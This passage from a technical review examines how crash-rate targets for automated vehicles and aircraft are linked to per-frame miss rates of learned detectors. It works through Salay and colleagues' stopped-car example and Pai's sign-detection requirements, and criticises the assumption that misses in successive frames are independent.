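Testers' labels are for single frames, but M is a property of sequences. The last step is therefore a linking expression, a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence from the probability of an error in one frame. The expression can differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, while a car whose surface reflects badly causes the same error repeatedly. In their worked example, they use one expression for all cars and assume that misses are independent.

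### The stopped car, worked through

In the example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h (11.11 m/s). Its lidar detector is PointPillars, a neural network running at 10 frames a second. The vehicle normally brakes at a comfortable 2.01 m/s² and stops 4 metres behind the car. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s². From top speed, a comfortable stop begins about 35 metres from the car and takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

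If the vehicle no longer detects the car, it stops braking and may speed up again. Using a physical model and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest interruption in detection that leads to a crash lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the car. This matches the braking figures. At that distance the vehicle is still travelling at 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of full acceleration, at 3.02 m/s², it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and an emergency stop from that speed takes 15.4 metres.

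At 10 frames a second, the interruption has to last five frames. The tracker keeps the car in its model of the scene until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes 5 + 9 = 14 misses. The pattern M is "at least 14 misses during the approach", whether or not they are consecutive. M includes some harmless sequences, such as two separate runs of nine misses, but Salay and colleagues count every sequence in M as a crash by setting the crash rate to 1.

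The figure of 14 applies only if the tracker is already following the car when the approach begins. If the detector has not yet picked the car up, there is no track to make up for missed detections. By the same braking figures, a vehicle at top speed then has about 13 metres, or 12 frames, before even an emergency stop comes too late, so the claim that a crash takes at least 14 misses is wrong in this case.

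Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on the KITTI frames with a car ahead, and separately on crowded scenes, where they expected more misses. To allow for sampling error, they raised each measured rate p to the upper end of a 99% confidence interval,

p + 2.58 × √(p(1 − p) / N),

where N is the number of frames. With p now standing for this upper bound, the linking expression is the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

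P(M | S, C) ≤ Σ (55 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.

They use 55 frames for every approach because a longer approach gives more chances to miss.

| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| At least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
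| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to a misperception rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one state in about 450 ends an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. The limit for the whole pattern is then

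1 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × (2.2 × 10⁻³) = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

### What the result amounts to

Salay and colleagues stop at this figure, so the rest of the calculation is not theirs. At 36,000 states an hour, the limit is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one crash in 126 hours. That is less strict than the limit of one crash in about 450 hours from the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, so the evidence does not show that this vehicle would meet their limit, even if the vehicle could hit only stopped cars.

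About 89% of the 0.008 comes from crowded scenes, although they make up only 3.5% of the test data and the detector did slightly better in them. Their bound is high because Salay and colleagues tested only 67 such frames, with a miss in three of them. Other treatments of the crowded scenes give very different results:

| Miss rates used | Nominal | Crowded | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bounds, as published | 0.067 | 0.110 | 0.008 |
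| Exact confidence interval for 3 misses in 67 frames | 0.067 | 0.154 | 0.13 |
| Same crowded miss rate, but from 1,479 frames | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| Measured rates with no allowance for sampling | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.00005 |

The second row shows a weakness in the published figure. The formula with 2.58 approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve, which Salay and colleagues consider acceptable above 30 frames, but the approximation is poor with only three misses. An exact interval at the same confidence raises the result 16-fold, to one crash in eight hours. The third row keeps the same detector but adds 1,400 crowded frames with the same miss rate. This would cut the published result to about a ninth, well below the limit of one crash in 450 hours. Developers who looked only at the 89% might retrain the detector for crowded scenes when they need more test data.

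Some of the assumptions make the result too high, such as that every intersection has a stopped car and that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. The test frames also included moving cars and cars at other distances. If many were farther than 35 metres away, where lidar returns are sparser, the detector may do better in the real approach than it did in the test. Assuming that misses are independent makes the result too low, possibly by a large factor, and so does assuming that the tracker is already tracking the car. Nobody has shown that the cautious assumptions outweigh the optimistic ones, so 0.008 crashes an hour is an upper bound only if the optimistic ones hold.

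The misperception rate also depends heavily on the tracker. If the tracker dropped the car after four missed frames instead of nine, nine misses would be enough for a crash. The probability of that many in a nominal scene is about 0.01, roughly 900 times the probability of 14 misses. A limit on the detector's misses is therefore valid only for the tracker, brakes and driving policy the analyst used to derive it.

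### Metrics that count only dangerous errors

Salay and colleagues call miss rates like the 0.052 in the example risk-aware metrics. For a given situation, condition and type of error, the metric is

m = (test frames with the dangerous error) / (all test frames from that situation and condition).

The formal definition misprints the symbol for "in" as "not in", so it counts the frames without the dangerous error and would give the detector a score of 0.948 instead of 0.052. The case study correctly counts the misses, but one of its formulas also contains an error. It sums from one miss upwards when it should start at 14, as the linking expression after it does.

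Developers usually report recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Average precision combines the two over all settings of the detector's confidence threshold. These measures weight every object equally. If a detector finds ten of the 11 cars in a scene, its recall is 91% whether it missed a parked car across the street or the stopped car straight ahead. The risk-aware metric counts no error in the first case and one in the second. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* likewise criticizes the established metrics for not showing whether the output is good enough to drive safely.

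Other metrics also weight errors by danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance, size and the damage a collision could do into a single safety score. Other metrics in the review compare what the vehicle would do with the detector's output and with the correct output, and penalise the detector if the difference is dangerous. Such scores are useful for comparing two detectors, and a single number is easier to report than the dozens of metrics that ISCaP can generate. But a safety score of 0.9 does not convert into crashes per hour, whereas a risk-aware metric leads directly to a crash rate because it is the probability used in the linking expression.

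Developers can also account for how dangerous each error is during training. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, estimated how much each perception error raises the risk for the whole system, given how the controller reacts to it. They penalised risky errors more heavily in training and generated extra training data where risk was high. In a simulated system that sees and avoids other aircraft, this cut the collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline. The crash rate could still be too high after such an improvement, so the developer also needs to calculate the crash rate from miss rates.

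### What the residual term hides

The final result in the stopped-car example is γ(res) + 2.20 × 10⁻⁷, and Salay and colleagues don't give γ(res) a value. It covers left turns, pedestrians, cyclists, merging traffic and every other situation in which a perception error could cause a crash. It also includes some crashes into stopped cars, because the example assumes that once the detector has found the car, the vehicle knows the car's position and speed correctly. A vehicle that places the car in the next lane, or takes it to be moving, can hit it even if the detector never missed it. The figure of 0.008 crashes an hour therefore covers only crashes caused by failing to detect a stopped car.

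A complete safety case would have a pattern for each known hazard, and the residual would cover only what the hazard analysis overlooked. For a starting value, Salay and colleagues use a list of pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. If the patterns cover the whole list, the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the residual, but the analyst still has to multiply this share by a crash rate. At one crash in 450 hours, 0.6% comes to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ crashes an hour. With a target of 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, the residual alone would reach or exceed the target unless fewer than one in 130 of these crashes injured anybody.

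The 0.6% is also based on crashes by human drivers. People seldom brake hard for the shadow of a bridge or fail to recognise an overturned lorry in daylight, but a learned component may do both. Such crashes can be rare in the NHTSA statistics but common for an automated vehicle. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the figure depends on human crash data applying to automated vehicles, and no calculation within the template can test this. An assessor should ask for the residual first, because if it is a guess, the safety case is no more reliable than that guess, however carefully the other patterns are bounded.

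### An earlier analysis without the independence assumption

Before ISCaP, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues had linked a vehicle's target to its perception component in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Their imaginary vehicle drives at constant speed on a straight road where stationary objects sometimes block the lane. In each frame the component estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the vehicle brakes fully as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the component gets several chances, say k of them, before it is too late. A crash requires all k estimates to be too long:

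expected collisions = P(all k estimates too long) × expected number of objects.

The errors in successive frames are related in some unknown way. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid the question by assuming the worst. All k errors cannot occur together more often than the least likely of them occurs alone, so

P(all k estimates too long) ≤ the smallest of the k error probabilities.

In their example, the target is at most one collision in 100,000 km. Traffic statistics show less than one object per 100 km, and tests show that the last estimate before the braking point is too long less than once in 1,000 approaches. The product, 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, meets the target. Their method also carries the statistical confidence through to the result. If each of the two figures holds with 95% confidence, the product holds with at least 90%, because the two 5% chances of error add up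 to at most 10%. Salay and colleagues admit that ISCaP does not yet handle statistical confidence systematically.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independent errors to prove that a vehicle is unsafe. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so independence is the best that a developer can reasonably hope for. If the vehicle fails to meet its safety target even under that assumption, it is not safe enough. The stopped-car example makes the same favourable assumption to put an upper bound on the risk. Without it, the misses of a detector that misses 6.7% of frames could cluster so that 26% of approaches contain 14 misses (0.067 × 55 / 14), compared with 0.001% if misses are independent.

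The cautious bound is strict because it is the same whether a component has ten chances to see the object or only one. The component therefore needs an error rate of 0.001 in a single frame, about a fiftieth of the lidar detector's. But the amount of test data remains manageable. For a target of one collision in a million kilometres at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate about 15,900 samples of the component's output and 26,500 km of road on which to count objects. This assumes that the true rates are half of what the developer has to prove. Showing the same by driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

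The earlier work presents a teaching example with no tracker, in which false alarms are harmless because nobody is driving behind. ISCaP handles a real detector and tracker and allows for conditions such as crowding, but it depends on an assumption that the earlier work deliberately avoided.

### Tests and extensions of the method

In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), Czarnecki and Kuwajima, two of the ISCaP authors, extend the patterns from perception errors to errors of any component. They also give a procedure for finding the dangerous sequences, which ISCaP mostly leaves to the analyst:

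1. Model the situation and the intended driving, and confirm that the vehicle is safe if nothing goes wrong.
2. Inject a dangerous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and find how long it must last to cause a crash.
3. Work backwards through the planner and the tracker to find which errors at their inputs would produce that behaviour.
4. Stop at the learned component, and set a limit on how often its output may contain such errors.
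5. Estimate how often it does so by testing under each perception condition.

If the rate is too high, the developers can improve the component, make the software that uses its output more tolerant of errors, or exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain.

Braking can be interrupted once or several times, and there are too many combinations to check each one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that several interruptions can always be replaced by a single one with a higher impact speed. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds cause an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds causes the same impact. Limiting the total length of interruption therefore covers all the combinations.

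They also separate crashes by severity, which ISCaP does only by repeating the whole argument for each level. For a vehicle that approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), normally brakes at 1 m/s² and can brake at 8 m/s², they find:

| Severity class | Impact speed | Total interruption that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (lowest) | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
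| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3 (highest) | Over 10.3 m/s | Over 3.57 s |

The shortest interruption that can cause a crash is 1.97 seconds, and an interruption less than twice as long can cause a crash in the highest severity class. A developer with separate limits for light and fatal injuries can use such a table to set a separate limit on each length of interruption.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their model on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted it to that system, the model predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe if the tracker was already tracking the car, but only 7 if the car was still undetected when the approach began. In the simulator, they made the detector miss the tracked car for 23 to 27 frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. No runs ended in a collision with 23 misses, 17% did with 24, and all did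 with 27. The model underestimated how many misses were safe, mainly because it assumed full acceleration whenever braking stopped, while the simulated vehicle accelerated more gently. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer.

On this evidence, they define the dangerous pattern as 24 or more misses in 56 frames. Using that threshold instead of 14 in 55 in the binomial formula would lower the figure for crowded scenes from 2 in 1,000 approaches to about 1 in a billion. A test of 67 frames cannot support a figure that low. It results almost entirely from assuming that misses are independent, and it depends more on that assumption as the number of misses needed for a crash increases.

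Published applications by other teams are hard to find. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the ISCaP paper. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also works from the top down, but it starts from a requirement on the system, such as detecting an object at a certain distance with a certain accuracy. It then models the perception system's departures from that requirement as random variables. In aviation, Pai wrote in 2025 that researchers in other safety-critical fields had studied how to derive a learned component's performance requirements from a safety objective, but that as far as he knew they had not yet answered the question adequately.

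The method also needs an interface where an analyst can define an error. A detector passes a tracker a list of objects, and an analyst can check whether the stopped car is on it. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that the backward step does not work for these systems, because nobody can specify a limit on errors in a signal that people cannot interpret. The vehicle-level part of the analysis still applies, so the developer can find out how long an interruption in braking must last to be dangerous, but not which errors inside the networks would cause it.

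## Setting a requirement on each image, and the problem of repeated errors

The stopped-car calculation used a measured miss rate to estimate a crash rate. Pai works in the other direction, starting with a safety target for an aircraft and deriving the highest miss rate its detector may have on a single image. The detector uses a camera and a neural network to warn pilots of no-entry signs, which mark the parts of an airport where an aircraft must not taxi. Pai also treats misses in successive images as independent, so the requirement depends on that assumption being accurate.

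### From missed signs to missed images

The fault tree for this system sets a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight on the component's failures to report a sign. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, but it is in effect a limit per sign, because the original limit was divided between two signs.

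The detector has to find the sign while the pilots can still stop the aircraft. Pai takes the figures from the original case study, Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The detector must work from at most 85 metres away, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilots take 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². At top speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the reaction and 20 metres while braking. This leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds of taxiing, in which the detector processes 12 images.

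Software behind the detector then decides whether there really is a sign. It confirms one if the detector found it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so the system overlooks a sign when the detector misses it in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign missed) = Σ (12 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12.

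Take p = 0.1. There are 792 ways to pick seven images out of 12, and each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, which makes 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight to 12 misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ is a quarter of the target. It reaches the target at p = 0.124, so Pai limits the detector's true miss rate to 0.124 and the rate measured in testing to 0.1. (The gap between the two also determines how many test images Pai asks for.)

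A detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be part of a system that overlooks only one sign in 20,000. The confirmation rule makes this possible, because seven separate misses have to coincide within 1.2 seconds. Other rules allow very different miss rates for the same target of 2 × 10⁻⁴:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Highest miss rate per image |
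|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.000017 |

(For the rules with five and seven detections, Pai reads slightly higher limits off a graph, 0.177 and 0.087. The formula puts both a little over the target.)

The drawback of the first row is false alarms. Suppose the detector also reports a sign that isn't there in 10% of images, again independently. If one detection were enough, the pilots would get a false alert in 72% of 12-image windows, compared with 0.05% if the software requires six detections. Pai's requirements cover only misses, and Pai says they are too optimistic until they also cover false alarms and confusions between signs.

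The result also depends on the choice of formula. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution with little justification and arrived at a limit of 0.19 per image when five detections are needed. With these settings, the binomial formula gives 4 lost signs in 10,000, twice the number Pai allows.

### Why misses repeat

The camera takes successive images of a sign about a tenth of a second and 1.5 metres apart, in the same light. If faded paint or low sun causes a miss in one image, it will probably cause a miss in the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) explains that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so detections close together in time are highly correlated.

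In one of Motro and Ghosh's examples, from the KITTI recordings, a lidar detector missed a car for three frames and then detected it again. The misses probably occurred because the car was far away and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the gap, the tracker gave a 99.9% probability that the car existed. After the third miss, that probability would fall to 11% in a tracker that treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, but only to 87.5% in one that models misses as likely to persist. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

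Some misses do affect only a single frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with cases where the detector's score for an object drops in one frame but is high in the frames before and after. Pai's confirmation rule handles these misses, but it doesn't help when the detector misses the sign in all or nearly all of the 12 images.

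### Pai's defence of the formula

Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, but defends using the binomial formula to set the requirements, though not to verify them. The requirements meet the target "by construction" because Pai derived them from it. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Pai concludes from this that any detector verified against the requirements will also meet the target.

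An invented detector shows where this fails. It misses one sign in 1,000 in every image, perhaps because the sign is dirty or mounted at an odd angle. On all other signs its misses are independent, with a probability of 0.0991 per image, so that the average over all images is exactly 0.1:

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0991 = 0.1.

The system overlooks every one of the difficult signs and about 4.7 in 100,000 of the others:

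0.001 + 0.999 × 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³.

That is one sign in 950, five times the target, even though the detector satisfies the per-image requirement. The difficult signs account for only 1% of its missed images. If the developers eliminated all of those misses, the average miss rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.099, a change too small for an ordinary test to detect.

Pai's defence partly holds, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs is itself among the requirements that Pai wants verified, and the invented detector fails it. A developer who tests whole approaches to thousands of different signs will therefore avoid this mistake. But the per-image limit is far easier to test, so a developer short of data will be tempted to test only that, even though meeting it does not guarantee the target. The argument from best and worst cases does not help, because a real detector can easily do worse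 than one whose errors are random.

Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in a 12-image window to 0.187, but this does not rule out persistent misses. The figure is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. Applied to each sign, it would allow at most two misses. A detector with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would break this limit on one sign in nine, so it cannot apply to every sign. As a limit on the average, it would be looser than the 0.1 that Pai already requires.

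### Other ways for misses to cluster

Misses can do damage even if they don't last for the whole encounter. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), a simulated car follows another to a red light while the software randomly hides the lead car from it. The simulation uses a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous frame was a miss. One setting controls how often the object is missing on average, and another controls how long it stays missing, up to 10 seconds. Piazzoni and colleagues separate the two because losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error.

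The rows below on runs of misses come from applying such a chain to Pai's 12 images. The detectors are all invented, and each misses 10% of images on average.

| How the misses fall | Signs overlooked |
|---|---|
| Independently (runs of 1.1 images on average) | 1 in 20,000 |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, the rest independent | 1 in 950 |
| In runs of 1.5 images on average | 1 in 400 |
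| One sign in 20 missed in half its images, the rest independent | 1 in 50 |
| In runs of 3 images on average | 1 in 33 |
| Seven misses on some signs, none on the others | 1 in 6 |

Only the first detector meets the target of one in 5,000. Lengthening the average run from 1.1 images to 1.5 multiplies the number of overlooked signs by 50. The detector that succeeds only half the time on one sign in 20 has no persistent misses, but it still does much worse than the one in the counterexample. Developers who know which conditions make signs hard to see can calculate the miss probability separately for each condition, as ISCaP does. This removes part of the dependence but leaves the part due to causes that nobody has listed.

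Differences between the images of one sign are less of a worry. A detector usually does worse on a distant sign than on a near one, which breaks Pai's assumption that p is constant. Suppose it has a 20% chance of missing each of the six farthest images and never misses the six nearest. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector can never reach seven misses. If the misses are otherwise independent, then at this threshold variation within an approach lowers the risk of losing a sign, unlike variation from one sign to another, which raises it.

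### A separate limit for each encounter

The remedy is to set a limit per encounter as well as per image. In Pai's example, independent misses at a rate of 0.1 use up 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the target, leaving 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for persistent misses. The detector may therefore miss at most about one sign in 6,700 in every image. Lowering the per-image rate further helps very little. Halving it to 0.05 cuts the number of signs lost to independent misses to a hundredth, but raises the allowance for persistent misses only from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Once the detector has reached 0.1, the developers should focus on the signs it misses persistently.

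The requirement can be written in four steps:

1. Define the encounter by the first and last image in which a detection is still useful.
2. State how many misses within it count as losing the object, given the confirmation rule or tracker.
3. Set the per-image limit, calculate what independent misses would use up, and leave the rest of the target for persistent ones.
4. Test whole encounters with different objects, and count how many objects the system loses for any reason.

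The fourth step uses the full target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because a tester who sees seven misses often can't tell whether they share a cause. A hundred recordings of the same sign provide little more evidence than one, since a detector that can't recognize the sign will miss it in all of them. Repeated errors may also concentrate the harm. If the one sign in 1,000 that the system can't recognize stands beside a busy taxiway, the system will miss it many times a day.

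Aviation analysts already set some limits per landing approach. A worked example in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) allows a learned component to miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000. The number of misses in the second step depends on how quickly the vehicle reacts. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which studies how computer faults affect object detectors, calls an error persistent if it is present in 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, about as long as a vehicle takes to react to a false target.

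Half a second may be too long for a perception system to miss a vehicle. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. Counting only the missed frames therefore underestimates the delay.

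Many persistent misses are harmless, for instance when the object is far from the vehicle's path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores each miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid the object, then combines the scores for each tracked object. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Such scores help testers decide which encounters to examine first, but Kaul and colleagues do not consider them a substitute for testing the whole system.

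The stopped-car bound of about 1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous approaches has the same weakness. If the lidar detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, the bound rises to 1.1 × 10⁻³, 11 times the published figure. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it again, and that such cars need their own linking expression.

### Checking for dependence

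A developer can test the independence assumption by counting the misses in each encounter and comparing the counts with the binomial formula. Suppose the testers record approaches to 500 different signs with a detector that misses 10% of images. If misses are independent, the detector should miss about two of the signs five or more times. The detector that misses half the images of one sign in 20 would miss about 21 signs that often, and the testers would know that the formula does not apply.

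This check detects only common kinds of dependence. With one persistent miss per 1,000 signs, a sample of 500 signs has a 61% chance of containing none, and the counts would then look independent. A good match with the formula therefore does not show that persistent misses are rare enough.

The labelled frames must also be close enough together in time. *PEM* (2023) uses nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, to estimate a separate Markov chain of detections and misses for each zone around the car and each degree of visibility. The recordings have labels for only two frames a second, so a window as short as the sign detector's would contain two or three labelled frames, too few to show how misses cluster within it.

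### Distances and other continuous outputs

A perception component also estimates quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian, and these estimates are always slightly wrong. The developer has to decide how large an error is dangerous and how often such an error may occur. Pai leaves such outputs to future work. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes borrowing a method from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machinery.

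The method requires that the share P of outputs within a safe range satisfy

P > 1 − L / D,

where L is the highest tolerated rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is how often per hour the system relies on the output. With the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and four demands an hour, at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the outputs may fall outside the range. This is the figure that Morikawa and Matsubara give for SIL 3, which corresponds to class E of the specification's six performance classes.

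They then express the safe range in standard deviations, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The shares in the table come from the specification. The ranges are calculated assuming that only overestimates of the distance are dangerous and that the standard deviation is 0.5 metres.

| Class | Highest share of dangerous outputs | Safe range in standard deviations | Safe range in metres |
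|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.82 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 2.1 |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.53 | 2.3 |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.03 | 2.5 |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.45 | 2.7 |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.85 | 2.9 |

From class A to class F, the tolerated share falls by a factor of almost a million, yet the vehicle needs only another 1.5 metres of margin. This increase is suspiciously small, and it results from how extremely fast a normal distribution falls off. Nobody has observed that the errors of learned components follow a normal distribution so far from the average. In a test of 10,000 independent frames with normal errors, the largest error would typically be just under four standard deviations, or about 1.9 metres, so the figure for errors beyond 2.7 metres comes entirely from the assumed curve.

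Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution except that, once in 100,000 frames, the component reports the distance of a wall several metres behind the pedestrian. Errors beyond 2.7 metres then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times what class E allows. A test of 10,000 frames has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and the measured errors would fit that distribution well. Even if the errors are exactly normal, those beyond the safe range are about 14 times as frequent as predicted if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate.

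The way testers match detections to objects can also hide large errors. *PEM* models position errors with a normal distribution, and matches a detection to an object only if they are within 10 metres of each other. If the component places a car 12 metres too far away, the analysis records a miss and a false alarm, and leaves the error out of the distribution. A developer who sets separate limits for misses and distance errors has to make sure every dangerous output counts toward one of them.

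Repeated errors are as much a problem for distance estimates as for detections. If a tracker averages ten estimates with independent errors, the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.16 metres, and the class E range from 2.7 to 0.86 metres. But if all ten estimates share the same error, averaging does not reduce it, and 4% of the averages will be off by more than 0.86 metres.

A developer can avoid assuming a distribution by using the vehicle's braking to work out how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to be dangerous, and then counting the encounters in which such an error occurs. Vaicenavicius and colleagues did this for stationary objects. The count includes errors involving the wall behind the pedestrian if they occur in the test, but it can only support claims about failure rates high enough to show up in the number of encounters tested.

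## Specifying what the training and test examples must cover

A detector could meet a limit of one missed image in ten on clean signs in daylight and still miss every sign in fog, so somebody also has to specify what the training and test examples must cover. AMLAS, the guidance that Hawkins and colleagues wrote at the University of York, divides this work into stages.

### From safety requirements to data requirements

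Engineers begin with a safety requirement that would apply to any technology, for example that the component must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. They translate it into requirements that a model developer can test. Performance requirements set a score, such as identifying people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements list the variations under which the model must still perform, such as different lighting or body poses. From both, the engineers derive four kinds of data requirement:

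| Kind | What the examples must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Resemble what the component will receive | Camera positioned as on the real vehicle |
| Completeness | Cover the ways in which conditions vary | Sunlight, cloud, headlights, street lighting |
| Accuracy | Carry correct labels that follow one convention | Pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the road |
| Balance | Include enough of each important group | Both sexes, in a medical model |

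The last example comes from a model for predicting kidney failure, whose developers had trained it on data that were 93.6% from men.

The team then assembles three separate datasets, for developing the model, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road in fog, rain and ice. They keep these data from the developers, who might otherwise produce a model that handles those particular examples but not others like them. Where the data fall short, the team has to justify the gap in writing. For instance, nobody can collect many recordings of children running in front of fast cars.

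Hawkins and colleagues give 0.93 only as an illustration and do not derive it from a safety target. A team that follows the guidance has to derive its own figure from its safety target.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of the process to a car on British roads in daylight. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. They derived requirements for the detector, then for the data, and checked the data requirements against JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars.

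| Requirement on the detector | Requirement on the data | What JAAD offers |
|---|---|---|
| Find pedestrians from 50 m away | Pedestrians at all distances up to that needed for the decision to stop | Most are very close to the car |
| Place them within 50 cm | Boxes that hold the whole person and are at most 10% too large | No record of how anyone checked the boxes |
| Miss a pedestrian in at most 1 frame in 5 | A label on every pedestrian | No record of how anyone checked the labels |
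| Work throughout the operational design domain | British crossings, and the full range of weather and pedestrians | No British roads, fog, umbrellas or running pedestrians |
| Keep working despite defined faults | Images showing the effects, such as a scratched lens | None |

The exercise was useful even though JAAD failed most of it, because the team learned from each gap what to collect. A developer who looked only at the size of the dataset, which was drawn from about 240 hours of driving, would not have noticed that it lacked distant pedestrians.

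But the requirements are weaker than they look. Gauerhof and colleagues explain the 50 metres by saying that a car at 60 km/h brakes comfortably by losing about 20 km/h per second. Such a car stops in 3 seconds and 25 metres, and would cover 50 metres in that time only if it did not slow down. The other 25 metres could allow for 1.5 seconds of reaction time, though they do not say so. This braking is nearly three times as hard as the 2.01 m/s² that Salay and colleagues treat as comfortable in the stopped-car example. At that gentler rate the car needs 69 metres to stop, so a dataset that ends at 50 metres would omit distances at which the detector has to work.

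The limit on box size causes a similar problem. If a component estimates distance from a person's apparent height, a box that is 10% too tall makes a pedestrian at 50 metres seem 4.5 metres nearer, nine times the permitted error of 50 cm. The car in the study has a stereo camera, which can measure distance by comparing two views, so the limit may be harmless there. A team that used the same limit for a single camera would have labels too coarse to test the 50 cm requirement.

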